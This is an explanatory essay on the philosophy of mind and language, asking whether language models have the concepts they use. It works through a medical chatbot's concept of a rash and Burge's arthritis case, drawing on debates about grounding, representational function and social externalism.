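# Do Language Models Have the Concepts They Use?

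## Using a word and having a concept

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text and use words like "rash", "justice" and "red" much as competent speakers do. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the models have the concepts these words express or only produce what someone who had them would say. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that scientists have long asked the same kind of question about animals, infants and people with brain injuries. The tests devised for those groups can also be used on AI systems. The paper suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns highlight aspects of human thought and language that may be essential to what people mean by "concept".

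Suppose someone tells a chatbot that red, itchy patches came up on both forearms two days after clearing poison ivy from a fence. The chatbot replies that the timing and the place fit an allergic rash from the plant, asks whether any blisters run in lines, and advises seeing a doctor if the rash reaches the eyes. A nurse might have said the same. Yet the chatbot has no skin, has never itched and has not seen the forearms. What would have to be true of it for it to have the concept RASH, and not just a good command of the word "rash"? (Capitals mark the concept, quotation marks the word.)

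### What a concept is

A concept is a component of thought that can recur in many thoughts. Someone who thinks that the rash is spreading, and later that the dog has no rash, uses the concept RASH both times. Concepts are useful because they recur. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the concept BIRD. A person who classifies a new animal as a bird can expect it to fly off, and a person who learns that birds have feathers can store that fact once and apply it to every bird.

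Being able to sort things into categories is not enough to have a concept. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", but many of them could not use either category in a deliberate thought, so the encyclopedia does not count hearing the difference as using a concept. It must also be possible to apply a concept incorrectly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a criterion for genuine concepts, under which the difference between correct and incorrect application cannot rest on what merely seems correct to the user.

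Beyond this, theories disagree about the possession condition, which is what a thinker must be, do or have to count as having a given concept.

On the default view in cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, an inner symbol that refers to something in the world. The article *Concepts* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if beliefs consist of reusable symbols, a limited stock of symbols can yield an unlimited number of thoughts, and reasoning can be a physical process in the brain. For example, Sue's beliefs that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben together cause her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a belief need not have an explicit symbol behind it, since most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats but have never considered the question. To apply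 the representational view to a chatbot, an investigator would look inside the network for a state that refers to rashes and combines freely with other states. How much more the state must do is unsettled. *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on a book about concepts by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, explains that in Shea's account human concepts also connect to systems for perception, movement and feeling. But in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea declines to make that a requirement. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that researchers can define broadly or narrowly, as long as they are clear about what their definition explains.

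Other philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. To have CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. This view comes largely from distrust of inner symbols. Michael Dummett argued that an image or symbol coming to mind explains nothing by itself, because one still has to say what makes it stand for cats. Critics answer that the abilities view explains little about how anyone produces an endless supply of new thoughts, or about the mental processes behind the ability. Anyone applying the view to RASH must also say which abilities the concept requires. A dermatologist can recognise a rash by looking, diagnose one over the telephone and explain why it itches, while a text-only system could do at most the last two.

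A third family of views locates concepts in a shared practice. The philosopher Robert Brandom, developing ideas of Wilfrid Sellars, argues that a thermostat can respond reliably to cold and a parrot can learn to make the right noise, but the responses mean nothing to them. In his view, they have not mastered the role that a claim plays when people give and ask for reasons. That role, in Brandom (2018), has three parts: what a claim commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. Someone who says "that is a rash" is committed to the claim that something is affecting the skin, must give grounds if asked, and cannot consistently add that the marks are only paint. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes a related point with an example from Dummett. A person who could perfectly sort final chess positions into those that are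 wins and those that are not, but had no idea that players try to win, would not have the concept of winning at chess. A drawback of tying concepts this closely to talk is that infants and animals, to whom some researchers do attribute concepts, may not count as having any.

Some philosophers think concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. On this view, a chatbot would have the concept RASH if it grasped the right meaning. But "grasping" is a metaphor, and explaining it literally brings us back to inner states, abilities or participation in a practice.

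### What two people share when they think about Leibniz

A historian who has studied Leibniz's letters for thirty years and a student who knows only that Leibniz quarrelled with Newton can talk about Leibniz and understand each other. Their concepts have the same content, meaning that they refer to the same man. Their conceptions differ, a conception being the beliefs and information that a person connects with a concept. The student's conception contains little information and may be partly false, but the student is still thinking about Leibniz.

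Concepts can differ in cognitive significance as well as in content and conception. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same person, but a reader can be sure that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and still wonder whether Blair did. The reader's two concepts have the same content but differ in cognitive significance, because the reader has to find out that Orwell is Blair but not that Orwell is Orwell.

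A chatbot's conception of rashes includes a great deal of textbook medicine but no memory of an itch, a combination no ordinary person has. If this is only a difference in conception, it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks the concept RASH, just as the student's ignorance doesn't show that the student lacks LEIBNIZ. But if referring to rashes depends on having encountered some, or on having skin, the chatbot may lack the concept itself. Much of the dispute about bodiless systems is about which of these descriptions is right.

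### How a language model learns

A language model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the network receives stretches of text from a collection that often contains trillions of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

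Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the system on examples of good replies, then adjust it using human judgements about which of several replies is better. Post-training rewards replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, rather than for being the most likely continuation of a web page. Some theories hold that what an inner state represents depends on what a learning process selected it to do, so on these theories post-training may change what the system's inner states represent.

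Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated, because developers pretrained it to predict tokens. People who infer this ignore post-training and treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The warning is fair, but rebutting this one argument against models having the concepts they use does not show that they have them.

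"Bodiless" here means that a system has no living body and no senses of its own. This includes the many current models that accept images, search the web and operate other software. A model can process a user's photograph of the forearms, but it did not look at the arms and cannot feel them. Shea notes that a language model connected to a robot's controller might count as using sensorimotor knowledge. Such a robot is a borderline case. Calling a model bodiless does not by itself settle whether it has concepts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning, and the opposite mistake to treat fluent style as evidence of human-like understanding.

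### Authentic and performative use

A use of a word is authentic if it comes from a state or ability that meets the possession condition for the concept, and performative if it looks the same but comes from something that does not.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the purest case in 1981, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each input in a giant table of all possible exchanges. It could give the poison-ivy reply word for word, but on most accounts its use of "rash" would be performative. Language models don't work this way. Millière and Buckner report that they memorise some passages verbatim, but that their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Sceptics have a subtler suspicion, that models do well on inputs close to their training examples and break down further away. Small changes in the wording of a task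 can make performance collapse, which supports this suspicion. A good answer is therefore only provisional evidence of competence, and a bad answer is only provisional evidence of its absence, because models can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Playing a character can also make a use of a word performative, but it doesn't always. An actor who has learned a doctor's lines by sound uses "erythema" performatively, whereas a dermatologist playing the same part does not, because she knows what the word means. So finding that a chatbot is playing a role does not settle whether the system playing it understands the words it uses.

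Whether a speaker has a concept is easy to confuse with whether what they say is true or sincere, but these are separate questions. A parrot that says "it's cold" on a cold morning utters a true sentence without having the concept COLD. A medical student who calls a bruise a rash says something false but is using the concept RASH, since only someone who has a concept can misapply it. Similarly, a child who invents a rash to stay home from school needs the concept in order to lie, while a tourist reading aloud from a phrasebook may be sincere without understanding a word.

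Consciousness is harder to separate from having a concept, because the Open Encyclopedia defines concepts partly by their role in deliberate conscious thought. But the entry allows that concepts may also occur in non-conscious processing. Consciousness is also not enough, since the tourist with the phrasebook is fully conscious. Some philosophers think that certain concepts, such as RED, require a conscious experience, but that is a claim about the possession condition for those concepts and does not follow from the meaning of "authentic".

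### Which thing would have the concept

In the poison-ivy case, "the chatbot" can mean the trained network, which serves many people at once. It can also mean the one conversation about the forearms, or the character who seems to be speaking, a patient and well-informed assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey the arguments about which of these, if any, is a mind. They report that David Chalmers objects to the network as a candidate because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for any one description to fit. The hardware is no better, since one processor can handle many conversations and one conversation can move between servers in different states. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers settles on a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, with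 what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Jonathan Birch replies that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next, because apart from the similarity of the weights, only the transcript carries over. Beckmann and Butlin think this overlooks attention, the mechanism through which the network draws on its own internal results for earlier words as well as on the words themselves. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin also take characters more seriously than most earlier writers did. They describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In one of the models, four dimensions out of roughly four thousand accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles.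 This evidence suggests that a character has some orderly structure inside the network and is not just a tone of voice.

These arguments mostly concern beliefs and desires, and concepts may behave differently. Contradictions between a network's outputs in different conversations are a good reason to deny that it has a settled opinion, but a weaker reason to deny that it has a concept, because people who contradict each other about poison usually share the concept POISON. The belief that this user's forearms are inflamed plausibly belongs to the conversation, while the capacity to represent rashes, if there is one, was in the weights before the conversation began. The character a model plays can also have different concepts from the network. A model playing a peasant in 1300 portrays someone who lacks the concept VIRUS, whether or not the network has it. If the role is a consultant dermatologist,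 the character may have concepts that the network lacks.

### What it would mean for neither answer to be forced

An essay on embodied theories of mind, *the strong embodiment thesis and the bodyless test case* (2026), considers whether bodiless systems have the concepts they competently use or rely on grounding borrowed from the people who wrote their training text. It concludes, "Both answers are coherent; neither is forced by the cognitive science." The essay reaches this conclusion quickly, so the conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis.

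An answer is coherent if it is consistent with everything known about the systems. An answer is forced if it follows from the known facts together with premises that every party to the dispute must accept. If the premises only counted when every party did accept them, one stubborn participant could keep any question open forever. The parties must accept the premises that nobody can reject and still be talking about concepts: that a concept can recur in different thoughts, that a thinker can misapply it, that a thinker can have it and know little about the thing, and that it is possible to utter a word without having the concept.

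Both "yes" and "no" seem coherent at first. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on ability-based accounts, a machine can count as understanding if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds on benchmarks. It also sets out Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's account, on which understanding requires causal knowledge built on internal models of things, and learning from correlations in text may not supply that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an older argument for "no" from Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each conclusion depends on a premise about concepts or understanding that the other side rejects.

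The parties to this dispute disagree about what best explains thinking, not just about the word "concept". Giving the inner symbols, the abilities and the abstract meanings separate names would not settle that disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the same move would dissolve the quarrel between rival theories of moral goodness, which hardly anyone thinks is about a word. There is still a real danger that one side will make its view true by definition. The 2026 essay argues that this can happen with the strongest form of the view that abstract concepts get their content from bodily experience. If its defenders reclassify every competent use by a bodiless system as non-conceptual, they have defined "concept" and are no longer making a claim about cognition. The same objection applies to someone who lets "concept" mean whatever produces competent use.

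The hypothesis would fail for a given concept if one of the two answers contradicted itself or the evidence, or if an experimental result, combined with the shared premises, ruled out one of them. It could hold for JUSTICE but fail for RED, or hold for the network but fail for the character, so a test has to examine one concept at a time and specify what is supposed to have it.

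## RASH: a medical chatbot that has never seen skin

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether a chatbot that diagnoses patients from typed messages could have the concept RASH. Babylon Health, a private healthcare company in London, was advertising an AI that could understand how people describe their symptoms, although its product at the time only asked multiple-choice questions. OpenAI had recently built GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that learned to predict the next word of a text. Butlin concluded that a diagnosing chatbot could have RASH but GPT-3 could not, even though both would only ever receive text.

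### What the system is for

Butlin's argument starts from the claim that a state represents rashes only if it has the function of carrying information about rashes. The sentence "my skin is red", for example, has the function of conveying that the speaker's skin is red. It can do this only when the speaker's skin is red, which is why it is true then and false otherwise. A state without such a function might correlate with rashes, as smoke does with fire, but it could not be wrong about them.

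The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. To perform its task, a system has to adjust its behaviour to certain facts, so some of its parts acquire the function of tracking those facts. We can therefore judge what a system is likely to represent by asking what information it would need to do its task well.

A medical chatbot has to work out what is wrong with the user and recommend what to do. By far the most likely way it does this is by building up a record of the user's condition during the conversation, for example that there is a red patch on the calf and that the user lives in the tropics. The diagnosis will probably be right if the record is accurate and wrong if it isn't, so the record has a function that concerns skin. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way. Butlin argued that this required information about words and grammar but none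 about skin, and that GPT-3 could therefore represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

An obvious objection is that GPT-3 seemed to know things, since it answered 64.3 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly without any worked examples. Butlin replied that GPT-3 could name Richard I as the king before John just by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred this explanation partly because he expected GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions. That is a weak reason, because people also repeat misconceptions and still have the concepts involved, so Butlin's case against GPT-3 has to rest on its function rather than its mistakes.

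But people also used GPT-3 for tasks other than predicting text, and perhaps those uses gave it other functions. Butlin answers by distinguishing two kinds of function. An artefact's proper function is what its makers were aiming for it to do when they made or modified it, and this aim shaped its form. An expedient function is a use that had no influence on its form. A screwdriver's proper function is to turn screws, and opening tins of paint is an expedient function. Butlin holds that only proper functions settle what a system's states represent, because saying what a state represents explains behaviour by pointing to something that an earlier process of selection shaped. On this view, a worried parent who typed a child's symptoms into GPT-3 was putting it to an expedient use, which did not help settle what its states represented.

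*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this appeal to history. It proposes that a system has a "deployment function" whenever people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and that its parts have functions if they contribute to that purpose, even if nobody knows how they work. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of the plates, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming them. The proposal suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they mostly want to explain how a model does what people now use it for.

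If use is enough, the distinction between GPT-3 and the chatbot also disappears. The parent's question would have given some of GPT-3's states a function concerning rashes, provided those states contributed to the advice. The same weights could then represent rashes when used in a clinic and only words when used in a linguistics laboratory. Butlin's view avoids that odd result, but it implies that two identical networks could represent different things because their histories differ.

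### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reach a similar verdict on pure text predictors, but they start from the training data rather than the function. They distinguish a language's form, its marks and sounds, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how symbols can come to be about things in the world if a system can connect them only to other symbols, as in Harnad's example of a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

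Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at detecting patterns. After listening for a while, it cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. Its replies may pass for a person's. But when it sends the signal for "coconut", only the islander who reads the message connects the signal with coconuts.

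Bender and Koller expected the islanders to catch the octopus eventually. If an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no sensible answer, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Language models have since contradicted this prediction by often giving plausible replies to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. But even an octopus that was never caught could be sending signals that meant nothing to it, so fluent medical advice cannot refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. Their argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, though, and a chatbot whose developers have corrected its wrong diagnoses has also learned from something else.

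### Training on feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière build their reply on that further training. They restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the symbols that older AI programs used. They also distinguish several things that people call grounding. A word can be grounded by being linked to sights and movements, as "football" is for someone who has kicked one. But that links one inner representation to another without explaining how either comes to be about footballs. The problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

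The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can meet the first condition indirectly, because people write about rashes partly as a result of seeing them. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it through a chain of books and teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from people because they depend entirely on such chains.

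For the selection condition, they point to post-training, where human raters rank a model's answers by rules that include truthfulness. Whether "a poison-ivy rash is not contagious" deserves a high rank depends on facts about rashes, not on which words usually follow which. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about rashes, it has acquired the function of carrying information about rashes and can then misrepresent them. The model does not have to be accurate for the state to represent rashes. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, but their alarm states still represent predators.

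On this account, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. CLIP, a system from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct pairings, so Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing that could have given its states the function of being accurate about the world. For SayCan, engineers connected a language model to a robot. The model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but nobody trained it on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's movements added nothing to what the model's words were about. An agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual environment is a better candidate. It met unfamiliar objects with labels such as "This is a dax" and received rewards for carrying out instructions about them. In 2026 Coelho Mollo and Millière added newer robot models to the candidates,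 such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links seeing, moving and succeeding. So the medical chatbot's lack of a camera does not rule out its having RASH, but adding one would not be enough.

This account is weakest in its reliance on raters. A rater without medical training may reward an answer that sounds right, so training could preserve a state because it helps the model sound right. The state's function would then concern what raters believe about rashes. Grading answers against confirmed diagnoses would avoid this problem, so the case for RASH depends on how the developer graded answers about skin. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept, because training favoured whatever mattered for prediction and reward. For example, a state that responded in the same way to rashes, sunburn and any mention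 of ointment would not represent rashes, though it might represent something else.

### Going around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models have not solved the grounding problem at all. The models get around it by working with text whose authors have already connected words to things. The paper compares two routes from a question to conclusions about the world. For a question q, let H(q) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and let M(q) be the set that a reader draws from the model's reply. The reply is sound when every proposition in M(q) is also in H(q):

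M(q) ⊆ H(q)

One of their examples is a chatbot that invented a refund policy for the airline Air Canada. Such a reply is unsound even if it also states the real policy, because everything in a sound reply must be included in the reliable sources. A reply that correctly diagnosed the poison-ivy rash but added an invented drug warning would also be unsound. A sound reply can still be false, since the reliable sources may be wrong.

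In the diagram of the two routes, another arrow runs directly from the person to the world and stands for experience. The model has no such arrow, and the reader, not the model, turns the output into a proposition. Floridi and colleagues use this to answer Coelho Mollo and Millière. Even if some internal state tracks rashes, they write, the tracking is "parasitic" on the people whose writing supplied the pattern. Photographs and search results do not help, because they reach the model as more content, not as experience.

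Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept all of the mathematics, which defines when a reply is reliable. The conclusion about grounding comes from the missing arrow, which reflects a prior view that grounding requires perception, action and responsibility for what one says. Both sides agree that a text-only model is connected to rashes through other people, but they disagree about whether such a connection can give the model's own states content. The uranium example suggests that it can, since a second-hand connection seems to be enough for people. Harnad answers that people can learn new words from descriptions only because they have already learned enough other words from direct experience, and a text-only model has learned none that way. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but holds that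 their problem remains unsolved.

### Green skin

Even if the chatbot represents rashes, it may not have the concept RASH. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but that does not give anyone the concept EDGE. A concept must be able to recur in different thoughts. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this precise in his generality constraint, which says that a thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". In Butlin's example, anyone who can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" must also be able to think "my skin is green" and "this plant is red". A copper ring can leave a green band on a finger, and a chatbot with the concepts SKIN and GREEN should be able to make sense of a user who reports one.

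Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way of meeting the constraint. In the weaker way, the thinker would form the new thought if the right stimulus came along. An animal that can register green fruit and blue bugs might register a blue fruit only when it sees one, and might be unable to do anything useful with the information. In the stronger way, the thinker can form new combinations without waiting for a stimulus. A chatbot would do this if a user mentioned a rash but not shingles, and the chatbot hypothesized shingles and chose a question to test that hypothesis. Butlin expected future chatbots to need this ability.

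The chatbot in the poison-ivy case asked whether any blisters ran in lines. A system with the stronger ability would ask this, but so would a system that had learned that this question often comes next in such conversations.

Camp's condition concerns what a thinker can do, so a system could meet it without inner symbols that combine like words. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can meet it. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks either fail to recombine ideas systematically or succeed only by implementing a symbol system.

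Talking to a finished chatbot is a poor test, because its training text contains almost every construction and very probably some mentions of green skin. Researchers therefore train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial data whose contents they control. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers score almost perfectly when the test puts familiar words into new places within familiar structures, but fail almost completely when it requires a structure that was absent from training. A network that has seen only one or two levels of nesting, as in "the rash on the arm", cannot handle "the rash on the arm of the child in the bed by the window".

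Z. Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tests caused many of these failures. The networks had picked up accidental regularities in the tests' notation for sentence meanings, such as a link between a structure and its position in the line. When they rewrote the training data to remove these regularities without changing the meanings, standard transformers did significantly better. In any case, "my skin is green" uses familiar words in a familiar structure, so Butlin's example requires the kind of recombination that transformers were already good at.

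In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, making it infer the rules of each from a few examples. It then followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and could not repeat a pattern more often than it had in training. People may not meet the constraint either if it requires flawless recombination. If it requires only what people can do, occasional failures do not show that a network lacks concepts.

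More recent studies look at how networks recombine information internally. Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, where x stands for y and y stands for 5. The transformer first used shortcuts tied to particular contents, then learned a general procedure that worked for any variables. Tang and colleagues (2025) traced another transformer's recombination on an artificial task to specific components with separate functions. These experiments show what transformers can learn, but not what any particular medical chatbot has learned. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) had already found a relevant mechanism in ordinary language models, which tags a thing and its attribute so that they stay together. A chatbot needs something like this to track which child has which symptom when a mother writes that her son has a rash and her daughter has a fever.

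G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models can form a general circuit for logical arguments, but that information they have stored about the world can override it when the two conflict. A chatbot with this weakness might mishandle green skin because skin is so rarely green. People also reason less well when a conclusion is hard to believe, so this is a poor reason for treating models differently from people.

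### Models trained on tasks and tools

Butlin's contrast between GPT-3 and a diagnosing chatbot no longer separates two kinds of product, because current chatbots are language models that developers have trained further for accuracy and success at tasks. On Butlin's definition, an artefact can get a proper function from how its makers modified it, so this further training can give a text predictor proper functions that concern the world. The reasoning that led to "no" for GPT-3 can therefore lead to "yes" for its successors.

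It does not do so automatically, because training for good answers in general might include very little about skin. Post-training might also leave the states that respond to rashes unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still count these states as selected if they persisted because they helped the model give true answers, but a stricter theorist could require post-training to have shaped them.

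Pretraining may also achieve more than Butlin allowed. A network that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the board, and changing those states changed the moves it predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that in closed domains like this, prediction alone can ground a model's states. Medicine is a much more open domain, but predicting a nurse's notes well might also require keeping track of the patient's condition.

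Giving the chatbot tools raises the same question as SayCan's robot. Connecting a finished model to a medical database gives it a new use, which in Butlin's terms is only an expedient function. Training it to consult the database, and rewarding it when a later examination confirms its advice, would give it a proper function concerning the patient's skin. A system trained this way would be the strongest candidate for having RASH, though it would be unclear whether the concept belonged to the model alone or to the model, memory and tools together. To show that the chatbot's concept is the one people express with "rash", Butlin's argument also needs the premise that speakers can borrow a word's reference from one another.

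Whether one should say that the chatbot has the concept RASH depends on a premise: that training can make an internal state be about rashes even if everything the system has received about rashes came through other people. Those who accept this premise should say that a suitably trained chatbot has the concept if it can also recombine what it represents. Anyone who thinks that a thinker must have had some direct experience of the world should say that the chatbot lacks the concept, however its developers trained it. Both positions are consistent with the experiments, and a person can reject the premise and still be talking about concepts.

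## ARTHRITIS: borrowing a concept from other speakers

If Butlin's argument from function works, a medical chatbot can have internal states that represent skin complaints, but it may still not share the concept people express with "rash". It might divide up illnesses in its own way and mean something slightly different by every medical word. Butlin's answer is social externalism, the view that a language community's use of a word partly determines what each member's concept refers to. On this view, a speaker can borrow a concept from people who understand it better.

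### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles, and that arthritis makes joints stiff. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

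Burge thinks the man had a false belief about arthritis, and so had the concept ARTHRITIS, even though he didn't know that arthritis affects only the joints, which a dictionary would have told him. Burge then imagines the same man in a community where everyone, including doctors, uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, some of which affect the thigh. The man's body, history and inner life are the same. He tells his doctor the same thing, but this time he is right. Nobody around him uses "arthritis" for the joint disease alone, so Burge concludes that the man in this community has a different concept. The difference must come from the other speakers, since nothing inside the man has changed.

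The original patient reacted to the doctor as if he had been wrong about his illness, which is good evidence for Burge's reading. A critic might say that the patient had a private concept that covered thighs as well as joints, and was wrong only about an English word. In that case, he should have told the doctor that he had meant something else and was right about his leg. His reaction is not proof, however, because philosophers who think that meaning depends only on what is inside a thinker can still say that he simply adopted the doctor's word.

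In a later example, Burge imagined someone who believes that sofas are religious artefacts. Social externalists usually hold that even this person has the concept SOFA. Other philosophers think that people stop sharing a concept when one of them understands it too poorly or too strangely. A chatbot knows the definition that the patient lacked but has never had a stiff joint. If a missing definition does not rule out having the concept, it needs a separate argument to show that a missing ache does. (RED may be a harder concept to borrow.)

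### Elms, water and Richard Feynman

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that people use many words without being able to identify what the words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because they rely on others who can tell the trees apart.

Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both associated the same beliefs with "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had used it for.

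Saul Kripke made a similar argument about names. According to an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that a speaker associates with it. Kripke pointed out that a person can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. In Kripke's account, Feynman's parents named him, and a chain of speakers passed the name on. This chain, rather than anything the latest speaker knows, makes the name refer to Feynman.

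Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these arguments to language models. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, a model's lack of experience with mathematicians doesn't prevent it from referring to him too. They reply to the objection that models receive only strings of symbols by arguing that these strings have a history, which connects them to the things people used them to talk about.

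### Correcting a chatbot about "tattoo"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a rash on their arm, where a friend drew an anchor in marker pen. The chatbot has stored the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, so it calls the anchor a tattoo. The user replies that a marker drawing isn't a tattoo, and the chatbot stops calling it one. Philosophers have proposed three ways that speakers borrow concepts, and Butlin argues that all three could work for chatbots.

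One is deference to experts, which Burge and Putnam both relied on. A person defers if they are disposed to change how they use a word when they learn that experts use it differently. The chatbot changed its use of "tattoo", and in this case the user knew better, although the chatbot might be the expert on technical medical terms. But deferring means following people who know the subject. If the chatbot would also have agreed that a bruise was a tattoo had the user insisted, it was only agreeing with whoever spoke last. The network's weights also do not change during a conversation, so the chatbot may make the same mistake with the next user. Any deference is therefore limited to that conversation, unless training gave the network a general disposition to follow expert usage.

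Laura and François Schroeter propose a different mechanism that doesn't need experts. Someone who thinks about Orwell on two occasions takes for granted that both thoughts are about the same man. The Schroeters argue that people treat one another's words the same way. If someone mentions an architectural genre called "prairie style", a listener who has never heard of it acquires a concept that automatically refers to whatever the phrase refers to. The user's correction worked because the chatbot treated the user's word "tattoo" and its own as guaranteed to refer to the same thing. If it had treated them as two words that happened to be spelled alike, the correction would have given it no grounds to change anything.

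Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan explain borrowing by what a concept tracks. If you tell me whenever you hear a curlew, and I rely on you, my concept CURLEW can track curlews even though I couldn't recognise their call. Fodor compared this to relying on a scientific instrument. Similarly, a chatbot could have an internal state that becomes active when users report having a tattoo. Users are mostly right about whether they have one, so the state would track tattoos fairly well, and better once it stopped responding to marker-pen drawings. But it would track the word "tattoo" even more closely. We need something like Butlin's argument from function to say that the state represents tattoos and not the word.

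### Does a borrower have to intend to borrow?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot cannot borrow meanings in any of these ways, because words have meaning only if their user has certain intentions. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that, but most people would still judge what she said to be false. So Sita's intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the most natural interpretation was different. They extend the point to every word by arguing that a speaker's intention also determines which language's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

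The intentions they require are modest enough that a child can have them without knowing what a convention is. Sita has the required intention because a thought containing the concept of the animal caused her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models lack even intentions of this kind. A model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. Developers train it at every stage to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens. It also selects its words partly at random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

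These reasons are weaker than they look. The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step inside the network. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word and then replaces it with one that depends on the surrounding text, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. The argument from training is an example of the redescription fallacy. People also give inconsistent answers without losing the concepts involved. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that any set of vectors could be interpreted in endlessly many ways, but the same is true of any pattern of activity in Sita's brain, and they don't conclude that her thoughts are meaningless.

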